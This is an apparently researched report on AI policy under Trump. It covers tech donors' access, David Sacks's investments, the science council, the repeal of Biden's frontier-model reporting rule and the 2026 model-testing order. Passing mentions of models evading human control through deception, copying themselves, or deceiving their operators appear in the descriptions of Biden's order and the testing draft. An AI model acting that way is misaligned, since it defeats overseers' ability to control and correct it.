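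That is hard to separate from their complaints about policy, since people usually ask to see a president because they want him to change something. By their own account, the two men had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had not been shut out of his administration. Horowitz later gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, the same amount he had given to Trump's side.

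The full $11 million should not be treated as money spent on AI policy, because both donors also have interests in cryptocurrency that could explain their gifts on their own. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has at least 125 active investments in crypto and at least 125 in AI, and its founders said they had asked at least six times to meet the regulator who was suing crypto companies. Tools for Humanity has its own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin.

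The filings don't explain why Musk gave $5 million or why the Brockmans gave $25 million. NOTUS, a Washington news site, points out that Musk gave only weeks after his public break with Trump, so the gift may have been a peace offering. The Brockmans' gift was about a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* found AI executives among a group of very large donors who had previously given little or nothing to federal campaigns. It suggests that such gifts could help Republicans in the midterms and endear the donors to Trump.

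### David Sacks and his investments

In 2024 Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, where tickets cost up to $500,000 a couple. After the election Trump made him the White House's AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, reports in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that he advised on the administration's AI Action Plan and on executive orders that removed obstacles to building AI infrastructure. He also helped negotiate the deal that let Nvidia sell AI chips to China and the United Arab Emirates.

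While he did this, Sacks kept his ties to Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He could do so because he was a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. Public Citizen accuses the administration of using the category to get around the ethics and transparency rules that bind ordinary officials. Federal law still bars even part-time officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI. Such a waiver requires a finding that the official's remaining interests are too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work.

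Critics doubt that finding. Sacks disclosed that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto investments, and he said he had sold most of his AI assets. But the *New York Times* reviewed his disclosures and counted 708 remaining investments in technology companies, at least 449 of them with ties to AI.

The number of AI-related holdings does not show how much they were worth. A venture capital firm holds small stakes in many start-ups, most of which will fail, and by 2025 nearly every software company could claim some tie to AI. Four hundred tiny stakes might be worth less than one good one. But Sacks was arguing for lighter rules across the whole industry, which could raise the value of hundreds of holdings at once, and a test of whether each interest is small does not account well for that. Outsiders cannot determine the holdings' value because private companies have no public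 share price. Sacks had been a technology investor for years and may well have held the same opinions without these investments, but conflict-of-interest rules are meant to spare the public from having to guess whether they influenced him.

Sacks left the job in late March 2026. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over his role, and that people saw them as more hands-on and more concerned with security. Sacks had been out of the post for almost six months when he dismissed the September warnings about extinction as a ploy. But he stayed in Trump's circle, becoming co-chairman of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) alongside Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser.

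### The president's science council

PCAST is an outside panel whose members the president appoints. It makes recommendations and has no power to issue rules. Earlier councils consisted of doctors, academics and research scientists, according to the Revolving Door Project, which counts only one scientist among the 13 members of the first group Trump announced. The other 12 are technology executives and investors. The following people are on the council:

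| Member | Main business | Gifts to Trump or Republicans, from the member or the company |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks (co-chairman) | Craft Ventures, an investor in AI and crypto | $400,000 and a $12 million fundraiser in 2024 |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and many other AI companies | More than $5 million in 2024 and $3 million to MAGA Inc. |
| Sergey Brin | Google, which he co-founded | More than $400,000 to the Republican National Committee; $1 million to the inauguration from Google |
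| Safra Catz | Oracle, which runs data centers | $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024 |
| Michael Dell | Dell, which sold about $30 billion of AI servers in its 2026 financial year | None listed |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo, which develops small nuclear reactors | More than $50,000 to the Republican National Committee |
| Fred Ehrsam | Coinbase and Paradigm, in crypto and AI investment | $1 million to the inauguration |
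| Larry Ellison | Oracle, which he chairs | Tens of millions of dollars to groups backing Republicans in Congress |
| David Friedberg | The Production Board, an investor; co-host of Sacks's podcast, *All-In* | None listed |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | $1 million to the inauguration and an undisclosed sum for the ballroom, both from Nvidia |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $1 million to the inauguration and an undisclosed sum for the ballroom, both from Meta |

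Dell and his wife have also given $6.25 billion to "Trump Accounts", a government savings program for children. The money goes to the children, but it paid for a large expansion of a program named after the president.

Almost all of the council's members would make money if the country built AI faster, including DeWitte, who expects data centers to need his reactors. That is a stronger criticism than saying the council has only one scientist, which is slightly harsh. Huang trained as an electrical engineer and Brin as a computer scientist, and both know far more about AI than most professors of medicine would. A council like this can give excellent advice on chips, power and factories, but it is badly placed to advise a president on whether the whole industry should slow down, because a slowdown would cost most of its members a lot of money.

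Seats on the council do not correspond to the size of donations. Brockman and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, but neither he nor Altman was among the first appointees. DeWitte got a seat after giving the party about $50,000, and he already had a link to the administration because Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on Oklo's board. In Friedberg's case, friendship with Sacks seems to have mattered at least as much as money. Large donors may have received other things they valued more than a seat.

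### Dinners, phone calls and state visits

Much of the industry's contact with Trump happens outside any council. In the month before the inauguration, Bezos, Cook, Zuckerberg, Brin, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates visited Mar-a-Lago, Trump's private club in Florida, to meet or dine with him. Several of them had prominent places at the inauguration. The next day, Altman and Ellison joined Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers.

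Huang has given the most detailed account of his access. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Nvidia "a national treasure" and invited him to call whenever he needed the president or the administration. Huang said the offer was genuine and that whenever he called with a request or a concern, "they're always available". He has also attended a Mar-a-Lago dinner that cost $1 million a head, and he accompanied Trump on state visits to the Middle East and the United Kingdom, where the governments announced technology deals.

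Huang probably did not need to donate to gain access. Nvidia makes the chips that the administration wants to keep from some countries and sell to others, so any commerce secretary would take his calls. His gifts may have made the relationship warmer. Unlike others, he has the chance to respond within hours when a decision threatens his business, without waiting for a public comment period. His critics lack that direct access, and they may learn of the conversation only if he mentions it publicly, such as on a podcast.

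Such calls have sometimes come at decisive moments. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a few very rich men got through to the president in May 2026 and persuaded him to hold back an order on testing AI models.

Trump also makes demands of tech companies. In 2025 Amazon was considering a plan to show customers how much his tariffs had added to prices. Trump phoned Bezos in anger, and the company abandoned the plan. "Jeff Bezos was very nice," Trump told reporters afterwards. The president can use a company's direct contact with him to put pressure on it, and a company that has given to his inauguration and ballroom risks losing its relationship with him if it refuses.

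Tech executives can also gain access to the White House without donating. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who does not appear among the donors in the tables, had lunch with Trump two weeks after the president publicly attacked him in mid-September 2026. Anthropic had one of the most capable models in the world, and the White House wanted Amodei's signature on its accord.

### Payments to the Trump family

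Amazon has made deals that could benefit the Trumps personally. When Bezos and his fiancée met the Trumps before the inauguration, Melania Trump pitched him a documentary about herself. Amazon agreed to pay $40 million to license it, while the next-best offer, from Disney, was $14 million. Public Citizen, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that more than 70% of Amazon's payment, or at least $28 million, was to go to her directly. Amazon spent another $35 million promoting the film, which had earned $16.6 million by early March 2026. The company also licensed old episodes of Trump's reality show, *The Apprentice*, from which he probably profits as an executive producer.

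Amazon paid almost triple a rival's offer for the film when the subject's husband was about to run the government that regulates Amazon and buys its cloud services. Amazon may have overestimated the audience, as film companies sometimes do, but the gap between the offers still needs an explanation. The payments give the Trumps a reason to think well of Amazon, but they don't give the family a financial interest in AI, because the Trumps would earn the same from the film whether federal AI rules were strict or loose. This is a different problem from owning shares that rise when the government drops a safety rule.

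Ehrsam also has a more distant link to Trump through Josh Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law. Kushner's firm, Thrive Capital, has invested in a brain-technology company that Ehrsam co-founded. Kushner is neither an official nor a member of the president's household, and investing in a start-up alongside a member of PCAST is weak evidence of access to the White House.

### The case for the donors and the White House

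Governments need to talk to AI companies to make sensible policy, because most of the people who know what a frontier model can do, how many chips it needs and what a new rule would cost work in the industry. Biden's senior officials met Andreessen and Horowitz for the same reason, and Trump should ask how chips work before restricting their export. This need for expertise justifies phone calls and seats for some executives on a council, but it does not explain why the council needs so few people from outside the industry or why anyone should have to pay $1 million to attend a dinner.

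The donors also disagree with one another, so it is misleading to describe them as all wanting the same thing. In September 2026 Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's plan to slow the most advanced work, while Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger. All four, or their companies, had given to the inauguration. People with access to Trump have therefore been telling him opposite things about whether AI could kill everyone. They agree more on other questions. Few want dozens of different state laws, and all want plenty of electricity.

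Trump denies that donors get anything in return. Shortly after his inauguration, a reporter asked him about the billionaires who had attended it and about Biden's warning of oligarchy. "They're not going to get anything from me," he replied. He said he did not need money and the billionaires were smart people who created a lot of jobs. In a speech that May, he boasted that tech leaders who had hated him in his first term were now "kissing my ass".

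His claim not to need money is hard to reconcile with a super PAC that later raised about $459 million. There is more evidence for the promise itself than his critics allow. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's promises of deregulation were complaining by June 2026 that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Trump took the executives' calls but could still surprise them. That month, he cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models and signed a version of the testing order after all.

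## How Trump replaced Biden's AI safety rules

Biden's strictest AI safety measure required companies to tell the government about the most powerful models they were training and how those models performed in safety tests. He ordered it in October 2023, and the Commerce Department drafted a permanent version in September 2024. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration dropped the draft late that year. The government still tests frontier models, but companies now take part voluntarily.

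### What Biden's order required

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of which have little to do with catastrophe. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction.

The order comes closest in its rules for "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception (the loss-of-control problem).

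Companies building such a model, or planning to, had to report their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They had to say who held the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing guidelines, those results had to include any tests the company had run of whether the model could copy itself, influence events, find software flaws or help someone make bioweapons.

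These were duties to report, and nothing more. A company could send in alarming results and release the model the next day.

Nobody knows what a model can do before training it, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for the model's abilities. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

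Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory do 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

### The use of the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to report any of this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defense.

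Commerce explained its reasoning in the proposed rule, published on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and they will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The department argued that the government must therefore know who is building those models and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It must also know whether the models are reliable, because an unreliable model inside a weapon could kill people, and it must prepare for enemies who use such models.

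Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group in the political network that Charles Koch built, called this an abuse of the act and asked Commerce to withdraw the rule. The objection has some force because the later steps of the argument turn a law about military supply into ongoing monitoring of dangerous technology, which Congress was not thinking about in 1950. But the early steps are ordinary industrial planning, and Commerce regularly surveys industries under the same power. The act is also broadly worded. It allows the president to get information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and asking for reports is a much milder use of it than ordering a factory to make something.

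The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, backed the reporting requirement in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Congress did not, so the requirement depended on who was president.

### The reporting rule of September 2024

On January 26, 2024, before proposing a rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building or planning dual-use models. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed rule on September 9 that would have turned that one survey into regular reporting.

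The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States, if they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them rich technology firms. The 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use", but Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had exceeded it.

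Suppose a company planned to start a large training run in September. It would have gone through these steps:

1. By April 15, it would email the bureau to say that the run was coming. Each quarterly notice had to cover the next six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about the training, the security of the weights, the red-team results and anything else bearing on safety or national security.
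3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.
4. It would file again every quarter. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

The government could therefore have learned of a frontier model several months before training began. The answers would have been confidential. According to a legal note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, companies that failed to notify the bureau could have faced criminal prosecution.

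### What companies and campaigners said about the rule

Three business associations commented on the rule on October 11, 2024, and none asked the Commerce Department to drop it. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, presented its suggestions as support for the bureau's efforts. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead of four times, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. SIIA (2024), which speaks for nearly 400 software and information companies, also asked for fewer reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year.

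All three said that Commerce had underestimated the work. The department had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or 333 hours each if there are 15. That is the minimum per company, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each, though the Chamber called it the maximum. The Chamber's better point was that the reports would need input from model builders, testers, sales forecasters, lawyers and the people who run the computers.

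Still, the cost was small for companies of this size. Even if the true figure were ten times Commerce's estimate, each of 15 companies would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but any start-up with enough money for 10²⁶ operations could also pay for the reporting.

The associations had a stronger argument about secrecy. The rule had companies notify the government by email, and SIIA pointed out that anyone who broke into one inbox might get both an encrypted file and the message containing its password. A collection of every leading company's security measures would be very valuable to a spy. All three associations also wanted assurance that the public could not get the reports through freedom of information requests.

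SIIA's letter is a rare source of information about the confidential survey. SIIA asked Commerce to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had suitable safeguards. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators usually advise a company and do not decide whether a model is fit for release. Commerce had evidently been asking about both pausing and the evaluators' role, so officials were already interested in who could stop a dangerous model, even though they had no power to stop one themselves.

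The Lever later gave a harsher account of the industry's position, reporting that AI companies including OpenAI had opposed the requirement, according to a French summary, *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*. Companies may have opposed it elsewhere, but in their letters the associations asked for a lighter rule rather than none.

Other critics thought the rule measured the wrong thing. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that Commerce should judge models by their capabilities rather than by the computing power used to train them. A small model can be more dangerous than a huge one. Capability is closer to what the government cares about, but a company can measure it only once the model exists, whereas it knows the computing power in advance. A sensible rule could use computing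 power to decide who must report and capability tests to decide what happens next, and Biden's order already went some way toward that.

The Future of Life Institute wanted much more. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed expanding the reports, giving AI company workers a confidential way to contact the government, and creating a registry of large collections of chips. The confidential channel would have helped with a weakness in the rule, which relied on each company to describe its own tests honestly.

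### The charge that safety donors shaped the order

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, faced accusations of buying AI policy before Trump's donors did. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was helping to pay for a network of AI advisers in Washington. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing officials' attention away from harms AI was already causing and toward rules that could protect the leading companies.

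In a second article that December, Politico reported that people at RAND, a research institute that has advised the military since the 1940s, had helped draft Biden's order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological security. The order's reporting requirements were close to what people in that network had been recommending.

Trump administration official David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Vice President Vance suggested in his Paris speech that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

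RAND confirmed that its staff had given the White House technical advice, and said its research was independent of its funders. Horizon denied using its fellows to push a policy agenda. Defenders add that agencies and congressional offices are short of people who understand AI, and officials decide for themselves what to do with advice.

The evidence for influence is fairly good, since RAND helped draft the order and its funder's priorities appear in it. But money is only part of the explanation. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, so he could probably have reached officials there without a grant. The order also devotes far more space to discrimination, workers, privacy and fraud than to runaway AI, which suggests that donors worried about extinction had not taken it over.

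The claim that the reporting duty protected big companies from competition is weaker, because the duty fell almost entirely on the biggest companies. Open Philanthropy did have connections to the industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Those connections are good reasons to disclose the funding and examine the advice, but they do not mean the duty favored Anthropic, which had to bear the paperwork burden.

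The question of whether donations and access bought Trump's policy also applies to Biden's, although the forms of influence differed. Open Philanthropy mostly paid for expertise, and it publishes most of its grants, while Trump's donors gave largely to his political committees and inauguration. But a fellow inside an agency may affect the wording of an order more than a donor at a dinner does.

### From campaign promise to repeal

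Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed it. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform. They called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and offered instead AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. Commerce proposed its rule two months later, so the rule was always unlikely to survive a Republican victory.

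Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, as he had promised. Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, lists the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, making it the 59th of 78 Biden actions that Trump canceled together. The list includes no separate assessment of the reporting duty or any other part of the AI order.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's global dominance in AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the president's science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

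This was more selective than the revocation because it let officials keep useful work, and they kept some. But it gave AI companies no new safety duties.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. Most are meant to speed up AI's growth through fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centers and more exports of American AI. Under the plan, the government's standards agency is also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. In a letter to Michael Kratsios that October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it "strongly supports" the plan (Richards, 2025).

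The plan does address safety, though some people describe it as having no safety in it. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a frontier model produced a particular answer, which makes such systems hard to trust in defense. It recommends a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. These are among the main subjects of research on preventing loss of control, so people worried about extinction would want more of this work.

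Under the plan, the government would also test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The plan is tougher than Biden was in one area, synthetic DNA. Research institutions with federal funding could buy it only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' own assurances, as the earlier system did.

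On the other hand, the plan only states intentions. It has no 10²⁶ threshold and doesn't require developers to report a training run or a failed test. Their cooperation with the government is voluntary. The plan treats loss of control mostly as a reliability problem for users such as the military, and doesn't discuss what the government should do if a company found that it could not control its own model.

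### The end of the rule, and what survived

The reporting rule stayed on the government's regulatory agenda, the official list of rules in preparation, for most of 2025, even though it had lost its main purpose in January, when the order it was meant to carry out ceased to exist. The administration removed the rule late in the year, and Raw Story relays The Lever's claim that the gifts to MAGA Inc. help explain why.

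| Part of Biden's policy | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs, security and test results | Ended with the order; the rule to make it permanent never took effect |
| Duty to report very large computing clusters | The same |
| AI Safety Institute, the testing body Commerce set up after the order | Kept, and renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024 | Kept, as voluntary arrangements |
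| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Kept in principle; the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement |

The most important loss was the government's right to require information from AI companies. The Commerce Department had the answers to its early 2024 survey, but those describe models that companies replaced long ago. Without the rule, it would not get new answers each quarter, and officials would learn about a planned training run only if the company chose to tell them.

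The change may have made little difference for companies that already shared their models. CAISI could run its own tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which in some ways is better than reading a company's account of its own tests. The rule would have mattered more for other companies. Tech Brew (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government advance access to their models. For more than a year before that, no federal reporting duty covered xAI, although it had trained one of the first models above the threshold.

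The loss can be exaggerated. The rule might have failed in court, and nobody knows whether the bureau had enough experts to interpret the reports. Those reports would have made models safer only if someone acted on them. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from leading companies in July 2023, before his order, so cooperation did not depend entirely on legal force. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement just when its test results become embarrassing.

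Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could demand the same reports again without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the act.

CAISI has survived under yet another name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It reports that the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer supervision could get a warning to the president faster, but it could also make staff hesitate to give him an unwelcome one. They also have no reporting law to cite when a company or the White House would prefer them not to ask questions.

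By May 2026 the administration was considering a formal government review of AI models before release, possibly led by the Pentagon. Tech Brew noted that much of the proposal, including safety evaluations and reports on risky models, had been in the Biden rules that Trump undid the year before.

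## The AI testing order cancelled in May 2026 and signed in June

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on testing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony. Several anonymous officials said David Sacks had phoned him that morning to object. Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text, with a shorter testing period. The case is unusually well documented because both versions are public and many of the people involved talked to reporters, most of them anonymously.

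### How Mythos changed minds in the White House

In April Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story, Mythos and other powerful new models alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. Officials were worried about hackers attacking banks, hospitals and government systems, and extinction risk had little to do with the reversal.

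Anthropic shared the model with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies through Project Glasswing. The White House blocked its attempt to add more companies, according to press reports that Kahn summarizes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the government scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely. So officials were already deciding who could use one company's model, without a written rule for when they would do so.

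Administration officials disagreed about what should replace this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", which would have barred companies from selling them without approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to be in charge of testing.

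### The tests companies already accepted

Five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, but they did not need its approval to release models. CAISI mainly checks for cybersecurity and biological risks, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

CAISI was poorly equipped for a model like Mythos. Kahn points out that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking skills found in parts of the national security establishment. CAISI may also be too small. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent 90 days in review, CAISI would have been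 reviewing about six models at any time.

### What the draft would have done

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. Much of it concerned the government's own computers. It would have given agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defenses. The Treasury would have led a clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes.

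The argument was about section 3, which set up the review of new models. It would have worked like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the country's electronic spying and protects its secret networks, would set a classified threshold for hacking ability. A model above it would be a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was above the threshold.
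3. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days.
4. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the draft, the 90 days would have come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public could have waited longer than that. Most press reports said the 90 days would come before the public release.

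The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, would have 60 days to design all this. They would have to consult the White House and the director of the Commerce Department's standards institute, which is CAISI's parent body. The draft did not mention CAISI itself.

The threshold covered only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not have counted unless it was also very good at hacking. Biden's 2023 definition had included all three dangers. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported the day before the planned signing that the order would put off deciding what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

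### The week of the cancellation

Science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had all worked on the order, briefed Sacks early in the week of May 18. Sacks had left his White House job in March, after long criticism of his AI investments, but still co-chaired the president's science council. He told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter testing window, according to a *Washington Post* account quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*.

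On Tuesday, May 19, industry officials received a summary that gave the NSA the final say over which models the order covered. Three people told Politico that industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14, and one said they had also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). A senior White House official claimed that the companies had all agreed to abide by the process, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*.

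On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began saying that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", the senior official told Politico. He reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating, and that government reviews would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The White House called off the ceremony while some executives were on planes to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

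In an interview on Friday, Politico asked Trump whether technology executives had expressed qualms. "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself," he said (Burns, Miller and Haslett, *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*).

### Who persuaded Trump

The evidence about Sacks is strong. Politico reported his objections, citing a senior White House official and two other people, and other news organizations reported them too. He had also made much the same case in public earlier that month. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

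The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is much weaker. The *Washington Post* reported that last-minute calls from all three men convinced Trump not to sign. Musk denied this on X, writing "I still don't know what was in that executive order" and adding that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg talked to Trump only afterwards. Both denials appear in the AFP report *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026).

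Other reporting does not settle the matter. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* put all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Trump announced his decision on Thursday morning, so a call during those hours could still have come too late to matter. Sources in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* described a different route, saying that Musk and others won by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and to the vice president's staff. Musk could have done that without speaking to Trump first, though it would be odd to lobby against an order without knowing what was in it.

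Both sides had a motive to slant their accounts. Testing was popular with voters, so Musk and Meta would not want to be blamed for stopping it. White House staff had just suffered an embarrassing reversal and had a strong incentive to blame outsiders.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "just something doomers wanted". (The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes the second remark to a government official, but Axios did not say who the source worked for.) Vanity may also have made him easier to persuade. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send more junior people.

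Sacks very probably changed the outcome that day. There is no proof that Musk or Zuckerberg did, and headlines crediting "tech billionaires" with the decision go further than the evidence.

### The case against the order

Sacks said that concerns about models like Mythos were legitimate and that the country needed defenses, but he objected to a permanent role for government. On his podcast that month, he said that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a lasting bureaucracy in Washington.

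His fear about compulsion is reasonable. Once agencies have a benchmark, trained staff and a list of covered models, most of the work of building a licensing system is done. A company that skipped the review might also look reckless, so the review could work like a license even if no law required it. Some people who want compulsory testing liked the order because they also saw it as a step toward a compulsory system. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, praised the signed version as the scaffolding for a mandatory system. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, responded to the signing by promoting his own bill to make reviews compulsory under the Energy Department, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

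But a later president could not simply change "may" to "must", because courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that had no statute behind it, as another Just Security article argues. Cancelling the order would not have protected the industry from a future president who wanted to issue one either, since Biden wrote his in 2023 without any such template.

The claim that companies were already holding back dangerous models became less convincing over time. It depended on every company continuing to hold them back, but by mid-June Anthropic had put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the market and the government had effectively taken them off the market.

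### The case for it

OpenAI and Anthropic both favored voluntary vetting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that his company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Both companies already gave their models to CAISI, so a formal process would probably have been less of a burden for them than for a newcomer. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

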